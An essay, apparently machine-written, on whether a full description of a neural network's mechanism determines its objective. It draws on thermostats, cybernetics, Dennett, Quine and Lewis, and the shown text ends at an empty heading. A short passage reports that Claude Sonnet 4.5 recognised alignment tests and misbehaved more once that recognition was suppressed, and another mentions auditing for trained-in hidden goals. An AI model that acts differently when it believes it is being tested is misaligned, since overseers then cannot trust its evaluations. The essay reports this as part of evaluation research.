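# Whether a Fully Described Mechanism Fixes Which Objective a Network Pursues

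## What the question asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well on some measure, such as how accurately they predict the next word of a text. The network transforms each input one layer at a time, producing intermediate values called activations. Anyone who has the weights can rerun the computation and record every activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the brain, whose internal states are much harder for researchers to observe or alter.

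Nothing in a network's weights is labelled as its objective. Developers choose how a network learns, but they do not directly choose what it learns. This has become pressing because large language models now write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the people who deploy them want to know what objectives they pursue. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their weights and activations, may help them find out. Barez and colleagues list the identification of intentions that do not show in a model's outputs among the purposes for which this kind of study is most needed. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that there is no established way to reliably attribute goals to such agents.

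Suppose someone knew every weight in a network and every step of its computation. The question is whether that knowledge would settle which objective the network pursues, or whether several incompatible answers would still fit. Better instruments alone cannot resolve this, because we have already assumed all the information they could provide.

### A corridor with two doors

A small example can define the terms. A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a red door beyond square 1 and a blue door beyond square 5. An agent moves one square left or right at each step until it leaves through a door or has taken ten steps. A tiny network controls the agent. It multiplies the current square's number by 0, adds 1, and outputs "right" if the result is above zero and "left" otherwise.

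The *mechanism* of a system is its parts, their states and the causal rules by which inputs become outputs. In the corridor, these are the weight 0, the constant 1 and the threshold. The *policy* is the complete rule for what the system does in response to every possible input or history of inputs. In the corridor, the policy is to move right on all five squares. Each mechanism yields one policy, but many mechanisms can yield the same one. For example, a weight of 2 and a constant of 3 would move the agent in the same way.

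An *objective*, or goal, is what an observer takes a system to pursue. It is usually expressed as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score. The corridor has three outcomes: leaving by the blue door, leaving by the red door and still being inside. A utility function that scores the first 1 and the others 0 expresses the objective of leaving by the blue door. A *reward function* instead scores each action in each state. Giving one point for stepping right from square 5, and nothing for any other move, expresses the same objective.

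An *attribution* is the claim that a system has a certain objective, along with the beliefs and competence that make its behaviour fit that objective. Several attributions fit the corridor agent.

| Attribution | Blue door | Red door | Still inside | Beliefs and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by the blue door | 1 | 0 | 0 | Accurate beliefs, good choices |
| Avoid the red door | 1 | 0 | 1 | Accurate beliefs, good choices |
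| Leave by the red door | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes "right" to lead to the red door, otherwise good choices |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

All four fit every response the network can give. Staying inside would be a failure for an agent that seeks the blue door, but not for one that only avoids the red door. This agent never stays inside, so its behaviour cannot show which of the two it is.

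The last row differs in kind from the others. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agency, defines a utility function as any function from the values of the variables in a causal model to the real numbers. Under this definition, every variable in the model qualifies as an agent that maximises a constant utility, because all its responses score equally. Such an attribution makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. "It wants to move right at every step" is a similar case, a *degenerate attribution* that fits only because it restates the behaviour. A usable account of goals has to exclude such attributions or rank them low, but that would still leave both seeking the blue door and avoiding the red one, since these are ordinary objectives.

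### Three senses of "fixes"

The claim that a mechanism fixes an objective may mean that the physical facts about a network make it true that it has one objective rather than another. If so, two networks with identical weights could never differ in what they pursue. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. On their view, the mouse's goal depends partly on its surroundings. If an identical mouse were in a maze where the yellow things are lemons, its internal mechanism would be the same, but we would naturally say it was after lemons.

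The word can also express the claim that someone who knew all the facts could work out the objective. Facts can settle an answer even if there is no general way to find it. For example, the text of a computer program settles whether the program will ever stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can work this out for every program. The difficulty looks more basic for goals. Facts about a network concern numbers and their effects on other numbers, so someone has to supply a rule for getting from those facts to statements about what the network pursues before any calculation can start.

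Finally, "fixes" can mean that the answer is unique, ignoring harmless differences. For example, scores of 1, 0, 0 for the three corridor outcomes describe the same objective as scores of 10, 3, 3, which come from multiplying the first set by 7 and adding 3. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which option is best, even when the options are gambles.

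Other differences are harder to classify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of someone who reaches the office and says that the keycard is at home. This person's belief could be described as the belief that the keycard is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere, and many such descriptions fit about equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same difficulty for goals. Wanting to win a tennis match is close to wanting to win it within a certain time, and wanting cheese is close to wanting this particular piece. Unlike rescaling, these differences would show up in some situations, for instance if an experimenter swapped that piece for another. So anyone who claims that a network's objective is unique has to specify the range of situations in which two objectives must agree to count as one.

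### The argument in steps

The case against reading goals directly from a mechanism runs as follows.

1. A full description of a network's mechanism gives its response to every input.
2. For any such description, at least two attributions that are not equivalent fit those responses.
3. Nothing in the description favours one of the fitting attributions over the others.
4. Therefore, anyone who reads a goal off the description needs an interpretive framework: assumptions about what counts as a goal, how rational the system is, or which differences matter.

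A full description gives every response almost by definition, but this needs some care with real systems. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so its "response" is a set of probabilities rather than a single act. Some developers also keep changing the weights after release. A description of one version may then not hold for the next, as Barez and colleagues point out for behavioural tests, so a full description would have to include the rule by which the weights change.

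The corridor illustrates the claim that at least two attributions always fit, and formal proofs extend this claim well beyond toy cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes a different approach and reaches a compatible view, that a given system can in general be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. It puts into mathematics the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

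Smith and colleagues explain why it is especially hard to infer what a language model wants from what it does. Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions supports a reasonable guess at the third. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. They have no comparable list of drives for a language model, and its apparent beliefs shift easily with the wording of the prompt, so they must guess its beliefs and desires together from its actions. The same problem arises with the corridor agent, where changing the belief attributed to it about where "right" leads reverses which door it seems to want.

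Most of the dispute is about the claim that nothing in the description favours one attribution. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* does not directly support this claim, because it deliberately covers only externally observable behaviour, and a full mechanism also includes internal states. If a network contained a table of scored outcomes and a routine that searched for the best one, most people would say that its internals favoured one attribution, and a defender of the argument would have to explain why they were mistaken. The corridor network has no such table or routine. It consists of a 0, a 1 and a threshold, and nothing about them indicates a preference for blue.

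Recent work on a much larger network shows how researchers use a framework in practice. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a language model that writes code represents its next sub-task internally before starting on it. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, they first defined a goal as a state that forms before the action, allows different means of carrying it out, and persists while the action goes on. In Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, they then found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) whose outputs encode the upcoming operation. When they copied those outputs into a run in a different programming language, the model performed the same operation there in as many as 96% of cases, using different code.

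This is good evidence that the model has states of the kind defined. But Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that persistence has another established meaning, holding to a goal despite obstacles, and that models of this size do not reliably show it. If the definition had used that meaning, the same weights and activations would have supported a more negative verdict. The definition is not arbitrary, since it has a long philosophical history and led to successful interventions, but it had to come from outside the network.

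### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The argument supports the conclusion that an observer needs assumptions beyond the mechanism to infer a network's objective. Some writers draw the much stronger conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about which objective a network has. That requires a further premise, for example that no framework is more correct than its rivals and no fact outside the mechanism could decide the question.

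Available facts can leave a question open in two ways that are easy to confuse. A map without a scale is compatible with many distances between two towns, but the towns are still a definite distance apart. Some people see a certain group of seven bright stars as a plough and others see it as a ladle, and no further measurement would show which it really is. The four steps above do not address whether goals are like the distance or the constellation.

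Rajcic and Søgaard come closest to the strong conclusion. They hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, by behaviour or by internals, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. One of their reasons is that the same goal can have radically different implementations in different systems, and even within one system. That is a problem for a general-purpose goal detector, but each system could still have a definite goal, much as spring-driven and quartz clocks all keep time. Their stronger reason is that a goal is difficult to separate from similar goals. Still, an observer who cannot tell whether a mouse wants cheese in general or this piece of cheese may be in no doubt that it is after food, so the example seems to show that the boundaries between goals are vague rather than that there is no fact about what the mouse wants. Rajcic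 and Søgaard ask researchers to state their assumptions openly and to use the methods only where those assumptions suit the setting, but they do not call such measurements fundamentally misguided.

Smith and colleagues take an intermediate position, describing the attribution of beliefs and goals to current language models as "in the best case difficult and in the worst case possibly underdetermined". They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. Several similar attributions may predict equally well in every situation that anyone cares about, and there may then be no ground truth about which is correct. Beliefs are still meaningful, because many other attributions predict badly. In the corridor example, the mechanism does not determine the objective, but it does rule out an agent that wants the red door, knows where it is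 and acts sensibly on that knowledge.

### Theory before inspection

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, the need for a framework has led to a dispute about which work should come first. Researchers in agent foundations, who study agency mathematically, tend to want the theory first. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by a member of that community, describes its title as a common refrain there, usually used to argue for delaying AI development until certain mathematical work is done. The essay doubts the refrain, giving about 65% confidence that "confused" is simply the wrong description. It argues that decision theory, economics and learning theory already supply many of the concepts, and that agency may be intricate in the way biological life is. One commenter replies that the prevailing theory, on which agents maximise expected utility,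 has enough anomalies to suggest that a better theory is yet to be found.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) describes the theory-first programme, which is to clear up the fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction, do interpretability that generalises robustly, and only then search a system's internal concepts for something suitable to aim it at. He explains his reasons more fully in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, under the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He argues that researchers who decide in advance that single neurons, or directions in activation space, are the natural units of a network will find a mess, because the proper units have to be discovered.

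Wentworth uses the example of a gas in a box. Collisions soon wipe out almost all information about individual molecules, so any observer who starts with some uncertainty, however intelligent, does best by tracking energy, particle number and volume. Wentworth expects the world to make some descriptions better than others, and his case for theory rests on that expectation rather than on proofs that many objectives fit the same behaviour. His view is therefore very different from the strong conclusion that there is no fact about what a network pursues. Someone who accepted that conclusion would have less reason to work on theory.

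The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues for the opposite order. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, the team said it was moving from complete reverse-engineering to tasks with measurable results, and was sceptical of long-term research without such feedback. The paper's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Alignment tests found a misbehaviour rate of 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers who understood very little of the rest of the network subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

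The example shows that inspection can be useful well before anyone has a theory of agency. Because the researchers had decided beforehand what would count as misbehaviour, it does not answer the argument about objectives, which the team does not discuss. One of the tests the team recommends has the same limitation. Some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others try to find it without knowing what it is, so the first group supplies the correct answer. Smith and colleagues, who work at the same company, warn that even this answer may not be reliable, because someone still has to establish whether the model acquired a motive or only a reflex from the training.

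## What a thermostat can be said to pursue

Unlike the hypothetical corridor agent, a household thermostat is a real device. It is simple enough to describe completely, and philosophers have argued about its purposes for more than a century.

The older kind of thermostat contains a strip of brass and steel bonded along their length. Brass expands more than steel, so the strip bends one way as the room warms and the other way as it cools. When the room cools to 19°C, the end of the strip touches a metal contact, which closes a circuit and turns the boiler on. A small magnet holds the strip against the contact until the room reaches 21°C, when the strip pulls free and the boiler turns off. Between those two temperatures, a range called the switching band, the boiler stays as it was. A dial moves the contact closer to the strip or further away, which shifts both switching temperatures together.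 With the dial at 20, the set point is 20°C.

Several objectives fit this mechanism in ordinary use.

| Objective | Room cools to 19°C | Room is inside the band | Room warms to 21°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room near 20°C | Heat on: room too cold | No change | Heat off: room too warm |
| Keep the strip near its 20°C curve | Heat on: strip bent too far one way | No change | Heat off: strip bent too far the other way |
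| Keep the contact open | Heat on: contact has closed | No change | Heat off: contact is open |
| Emit this switching sequence | On | No change | Off |

The last row is a degenerate attribution because switching on at 19°C and off at 21°C is just what the device does. The other three are ordinary objectives about different things: a room, a piece of metal and a gap in a circuit. They prescribe the same switching because the room's temperature normally determines the strip's curve, and the curve determines when the contact opens and closes. On a summer day at 28°C, the room is too warm and the contact is open, so the device is failing at the room objective and succeeding at the contact objective, but both require the heat to be off. Holding a match to the strip would break the usual link between the room's temperature and the strip's curve, but even then someone could say that the device wanted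 a warm room and had misjudged the temperature.

### Purpose as feedback

The example goes back at least to 1917, when the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, compared a thermostat with a candle flame. A flame regains its shape after a gust of wind, but only because the gust has stopped. A house with a thermostat offsets the disturbance, because the boiler replaces the heat that an open window lets out. Perry thought it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature "good" and the open window "bad", but he preferred to keep such words for more flexible behaviour. He argued that the thermostat responds because the room is cold, not because responding will make it warm.

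Feedback became part of a definition of purpose during the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between their current state and a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo is teleological in this sense, while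 a clock is not even purposeful, because its movement has no final condition. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for signals from the prey to correct it.

This account of feedback fits a thermostat well but does not identify its goal. An error is a departure from some goal, so an observer has to choose the goal before measuring the error. When the room is at 17°C, it is three degrees from the set point and the strip is a small distance from the curve it has at 20°C, and the boiler removes both differences at once.

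Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The thermostat partly supports this doubt, since the room's temperature seems the obvious goal largely because people buy thermostats to heat rooms. Later that year, Taylor published his own account, in which purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some future state and a belief, perhaps unspoken, about how to bring it about. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that Taylor and other critics mainly attacked the word "teleological" and the treatment of objects as black boxes. Both sides largely took the concept of feedback for granted.

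### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later tried to define goal-directedness more exactly, in the 1950s and 1960s. *Teleology* (Tugby, 2024) traces two central ideas through their work, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts its behaviour to stay on course when something interferes.

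Nagel formalised these ideas. Suppose a system is in a state G, and a change in one of its parts would take it out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directed towards G if the other parts change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. If G is "the room is near 20°C", an open window lowers the temperature, and the contact and boiler then restore it. The definition fits equally well if G is "the strip has its 20°C curve", because the cold air bends the strip and the contact and boiler bend it back. Nagel also required G to be distinctive of the system. But room temperature is distinctive of a heating system and the strip's curve is distinctive of a switch, so which G meets this requirement depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

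Most of the debate was about systems that seem plastic and persistent but that few people would say have a goal. A marble at the bottom of a bowl, for example, seems persistent because it rolls back when someone pushes it aside, and plastic because it does so whatever the direction of the push.

Nagel's solution, taken from Sommerhoff, was to add a condition called orthogonality. The relevant parts must be able to vary independently, so that the state of one at a given moment does not fix the state of another. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms control the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. The marble fails this test because its position in the bowl fixes the force that pushes it back. A thermostat passes because, if its wire were cut, the room could be at any temperature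 with the boiler on or off.

Tugby suggests that it may be better to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree, because Braithwaite and Nagel already held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. Wiener and Rosenblueth seem to have been comfortable with such cases, since they counted even a magnetic compass as purposeful in their reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950).

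Neither solution helps to choose between the room and the strip. Orthogonality separates systems that have goals from systems that do not, and a scale of degrees ranks them, but a thermostat could meet the first test and rank high on the second without having one goal rather than another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives this as one reason the approach has failed. He argues that no version of it can uniquely identify the goal of a process, because actual behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined. He recommends looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal.

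### Beliefs for a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) went further and ascribed beliefs to a thermostat with the same two-degree band. He allowed it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to thermostats was partly a provocation, since engineers understand thermostats without it. His serious reason was that thermostats measure and represent temperature in many ways, and the beliefs ascribed to them vary less than their mechanisms do. Such a description can also help with repairs. If someone has cut the wires to the furnace, saying that the thermostat knows the room is too cold places the fault outside the thermostat.

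In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter standard, which is that attributing a goal should unify cases that no single physical explanation covers. Describing an animal as wanting food meets this standard, because the animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, with no one chemical explanation for them all. A single thermostat does badly by it, because one short physical explanation covers every time it closes its switch. McCarthy's point about constancy concerns thermostats as a class, so it could be right even if talk of goals adds little to our understanding of any one of them.

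McCarthy also considered an alternative description, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He thought it unclear which description was better, though the alternative would suit someone who wanted to allow for errors in the thermometer. He proposed criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs and goals. For example, the set should be consistent and economical, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. He acknowledged that such criteria cannot guarantee a unique answer, so he proposed that a machine believes something only if every reasonably good ascription includes that belief. The same rule covers goals, because he treated them as beliefs that something would be good. If the room, strip and contact readings all count as reasonably good, the thermostat has no goal under this rule, since no goal appears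 in all three.

McCarthy expected that two different interpretations would rarely fit the same machine. He compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. He expected systems of practical interest to be like messages that are long enough, and pointed out that otherwise we would keep running into unresolvable ambiguities about what our acquaintances believe. A thermostat, however, is like a very short message. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy likened calling a thermostat intentional to admitting 1 or 2 to the number system.

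### Rewiring the device and adding to it

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, begins with a similar list of beliefs and then withdraws most of it. He argues that a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so its states support only a schema: some A is too F or too G, and to make A more F, do K. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could keep a water tank filled to a certain level or hold a train at a steady speed. For the tank, an engineer could keep the contact, magnet and circuit as they are, replace the strip with a float that closes the contact when the water is low, and connect the circuit to a pump.

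Dennett then imagines improvements. The device gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. A machine that looks for shivering people and shops for fuel would be useless for controlling a train. In logical terms, the device's internal states form a system of symbols, and each addition leaves fewer interpretations that make sense of all of them. Eventually the device's organisation determines a single interpretation "practically (but never in principle)". Dennett would then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room, partly because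 nobody can imagine another setting in which it would work.

The additions exclude some of the objectives in the table. If the device turns up the heat for shivering people when its strip already has the right curve, it is not simply trying to keep the strip in that position. But the additions also introduce new candidates. The improved device may be trying to keep the room at 20°C, using shivering as evidence of cold, or to keep people comfortable, using temperature as evidence of comfort. It may also be trying to keep its combined sensor readings within certain limits, whatever causes them. Dennett's argument works best against interpretations that belong to a different setting, such as the tank and the train, but the new candidates all fit a device that heats a house.

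Part of the interpretation also depends on facts outside the device. Dennett says the simple thermostat's state is about the boiler the thermostat is attached to. He thinks that what people's mental states are about also depends partly on facts outside them. A person instantly swapped with a double on an exact replica of Earth would notice nothing, so nothing inside that person distinguishes the boiler in the cellar from its replica.

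### The dial as a represented goal

One part of the thermostat, the dial, does seem to specify its goal. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* argues that thermostats have internally represented goals because changing a setting changes what they do in otherwise identical circumstances. If two thermostats in the same room have ranges that do not overlap, one will heat the room while the other cools it. The setting is close to the kind of inner state Okasha recommends, one that represents the goal and that the system compares with its actual state.

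The dial provides information that the rest of the mechanism lacks. Turning it from 20 to 22 makes the room settle about two degrees warmer, so its position is a cause of the room's final temperature. But the same turn also changes the curve at which the strip settles. Inside the device, the set point is only the position of a piece of metal, and if an engineer had connected the mechanism to a float, the same position would correspond to a water level. The dial therefore fixes a value without fixing which quantity it is a value of. The "20°C" printed on the dial names a quantity for the householder, but the device would work the same way without it.

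Armstrong answers the commenter with the example of a chess program that is unusually reluctant to lose its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and a programming error makes it overvalue them. The same ambiguity can arise with a thermostat. Suppose the dial is set to 20°C but the room always settles at 22°C. The device could be pursuing 20°C with a badly calibrated strip, or accurately pursuing 22°C with a mislabeled dial. Most people would call it faulty, because they know what the manufacturer meant the dial to do.

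## Goals as patterns that an interpreter finds

Knowing what a device is for makes its behavior easier to predict. Someone who knows that a thermostat is meant to keep a room near 20°C will expect the boiler to start when the room gets cold, even without knowing what the thermostat is made of. In what Dennett calls the *design stance*, an observer predicts a system's behavior by assuming that it works as its designer intended. In the *physical stance*, the observer predicts it from the system's materials, their current state and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, the observer works out what a rational agent in the system's situation ought to believe and want, then predicts that the system will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

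Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but adds a way to be wrong. The design stance fails when a wire has broken, and the intentional stance fails when the system does not act sensibly. In *True Believers*, Dennett nevertheless claimed that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when its behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the system really has a goal, so a network's goal would not be a separate item to find in its weights.

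### When a pattern is real

Some critics objected to the comparison with centres of gravity because they thought these points were plainly real, and others because they thought them useful fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replied that an exact definition doesn't make something worth taking seriously. His example was "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has a use for it. The constant utility function that fits every agent is likewise a well-defined goal with no scientific use.

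To explain what makes some descriptions better than others, Dennett used six small images, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones in each row to form five black bars, and added random noise, from 1% in the cleanest image to 50% in the noisiest.

One way to transmit such an image is to send its *bit map*, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. For the cleanest image, a much shorter message can state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. About nine dots have the wrong colour, and each position takes about ten bits, so the list needs roughly 90 bits. With 25% noise, a list of exceptions would be longer than the bit map, but the most efficient code possible would need only about 730 bits on average. With 50% noise, the bars have disappeared, and no code needs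 fewer than 900 bits on average.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. He based this criterion on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that nothing shorter can specify. Naming an image "F" and sending only that letter does not count as a shorter description, because a receiver who had to be ready for any possible image would need a different name for each, and those names would be up to 900 bits long.

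Degenerate attributions fail for the same reason. "It wants to do exactly what it does" conveys nothing without the full list of what the system does, so it gives no shorter description than the list itself. Even an ordinary goal may not shorten the description if the system is simple enough. For the corridor agent, the rule "always move right" is already shorter than any account of what the agent wants and believes about doors. Researchers have since turned Dennett's idea into numerical measures.

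### Chess in a world with nothing hidden

A larger example shows why someone who knew every physical fact might still use the intentional stance. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it was if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. An observer who knows this rule can see every cell and predict the next state with certainty, so they are in the same position as someone who knows every weight in a network.

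In Conway's Game of Life, some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it in four time steps. People who think in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a good deal without calculating the state of each cell, although stray debris sometimes makes their predictions wrong. In principle, someone could build a universal computer from such parts and have it play chess. A self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres wide even with cells a millimetre across.

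An observer who did not know that this machine was playing chess would see only a hazy glow, but one who knew could predict its future by working out White's best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of time steps. This prediction would be less certain than one made by following the cells, because the program might play badly.

This is a strong reason to think that describing a system in terms of goals can be useful even to someone who knows the whole mechanism. It is weaker evidence about which goal the system has, because the observer starts with the hypothesis that the machine plays chess and needs a scheme for reading certain streams of gliders as moves.

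### Two accounts of one person

Two people can also find rival patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses the simple rule for the bars and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown may insist that his is the real pattern. Jones can reply that the simple rule takes less work, which leaves time to place more bets and perhaps make more money.

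Dennett then replaces the dots with a person, Ella. Jones and Brown each have an account of her beliefs and desires, and the accounts mostly agree. Occasionally they lead to different predictions, perhaps even about whether she will kill herself. Both interpreters are sometimes wrong and attribute their errors to noise. If neither does better in the long run, and neither can learn from the other's successes, then one dramatic success for Brown does not show that his account is correct. Dennett concludes that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

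He does not think every interpretation is acceptable. A hypothesis is bad if an interpreter can defend it only by adding ever stranger assumptions, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

The example applies less clearly to a network whose every step is known. Jones and Brown make different predictions partly because they ignore detail. Dennett accepts that a close enough look at what happens just before Ella acts would favour one of them, but he counts this as dropping to the design or physical stance. Someone who knows a network's full mechanism can look that closely for every input, so no disagreement about its responses would remain.

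People could still disagree about goals. In a footnote, Dennett recalls his earlier example of two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He holds that there is no answer to who is right. The thermostat that always settles at 22°C with its dial at 20 is a similar case. However, Dennett gives no worked example of two equally compact and reliable accounts of a whole person, and argues only that nothing guarantees that one account will eventually prove better.

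### Quine, Davidson and charity

The argument about Ella extends one by the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone. He argued that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still conflict, with no fact to make one of them correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that, as a wider consequence, there is never a unique correct way to work out what people mean and believe.

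Donald Davidson accepted Quine's thesis but thought it almost trivial. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. If the comparison is right, rival goals differ no more than the corridor scores 1, 0, 0 and 10, 3, 3. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because Jones and Brown can make different predictions about what Ella will do.

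Davidson also gave interpreters a way to choose, the *principle of charity*. When someone says something false, they may have a mistaken belief or may mean something unusual by their words, and the interpreter doesn't know their beliefs or meanings in advance. Davidson advises interpreters to look for an interpretation on which the speaker is consistent, mostly believes truths and wants good things, all by the interpreter's own standards.

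In the corridor example, the principle of charity counts against saying that the agent wants the red door but wrongly believes that "right" leads to it. The principle does not help us choose between saying that the agent seeks the blue door and saying that it avoids the red one, because both interpretations give the agent accurate beliefs.

### Lewis's problem of Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Others now ask the same question about networks.

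Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and was not proposing a practical method. He assumed that the physical facts settle the mental ones as far as anything does. On that assumption, two physically identical Karls could not want different things, and if it were indeterminate what one wanted, it would be indeterminate in the same way for the other.

He proposed six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy, at least approximately.

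| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he should by our lights, allowing for his different evidence and training |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to speak truthfully and expects the same of the people he talks to |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
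| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally reflects what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours |

Charity and Rationalization are the main constraints on which desires the interpreter can attribute to Karl. In the method Lewis preferred, the interpreter uses only these two to settle Karl's beliefs and desires, and turns to his language afterwards. Rationalization alone rules out few attributions. Lewis takes it to require that Karl's actual behaviour have the highest expected utility of his options, or tie for the highest. Expected utility is the average score of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely Karl thinks they are. Since someone indifferent to everything always has a tie, all four corridor attributions pass.

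The principle of charity is a stronger constraint, but it relies on Karl being a person. Lewis's improved version assumes that Karl and his interpreters have roughly the same basic values, so that most differences in what they want come from differences in what they believe. This assumption is much riskier for a neural network, because researchers can't assume it has even the few drives they can assume in an animal.

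Lewis gives the interpreter every fact about Karl's insides, but the six principles of interpretation barely depend on those facts. The principles relate Karl's desires to his movements, evidence, training, and dispositions to speak. Lewis drew them from common sense and excluded specialised scientific findings because he thought including these would change the subject. So even if Karl's brain contained a state that represented his goal, none of the principles would require the interpreter to look for it.

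Lewis accepted that his principles may leave more than one solution. He granted Quine that they may not settle how to divide sentences into meaningful parts. He also accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and the confused desires of a compulsive thief are perhaps such a case. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he wrote, it would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

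Lewis called this a credo and did not argue for it. It allowed him to treat any proof of underdetermination as evidence of a missing principle rather than as a refutation. He still had to find the principle, and he later appealed to the idea that some properties are more natural than others.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". His original question would suit Karl, the person being interpreted, only if Karl were a unique being. If facts about others of the same kind also matter, even a complete description of a single network could leave out something relevant to its goals.

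### Goals as inner representations

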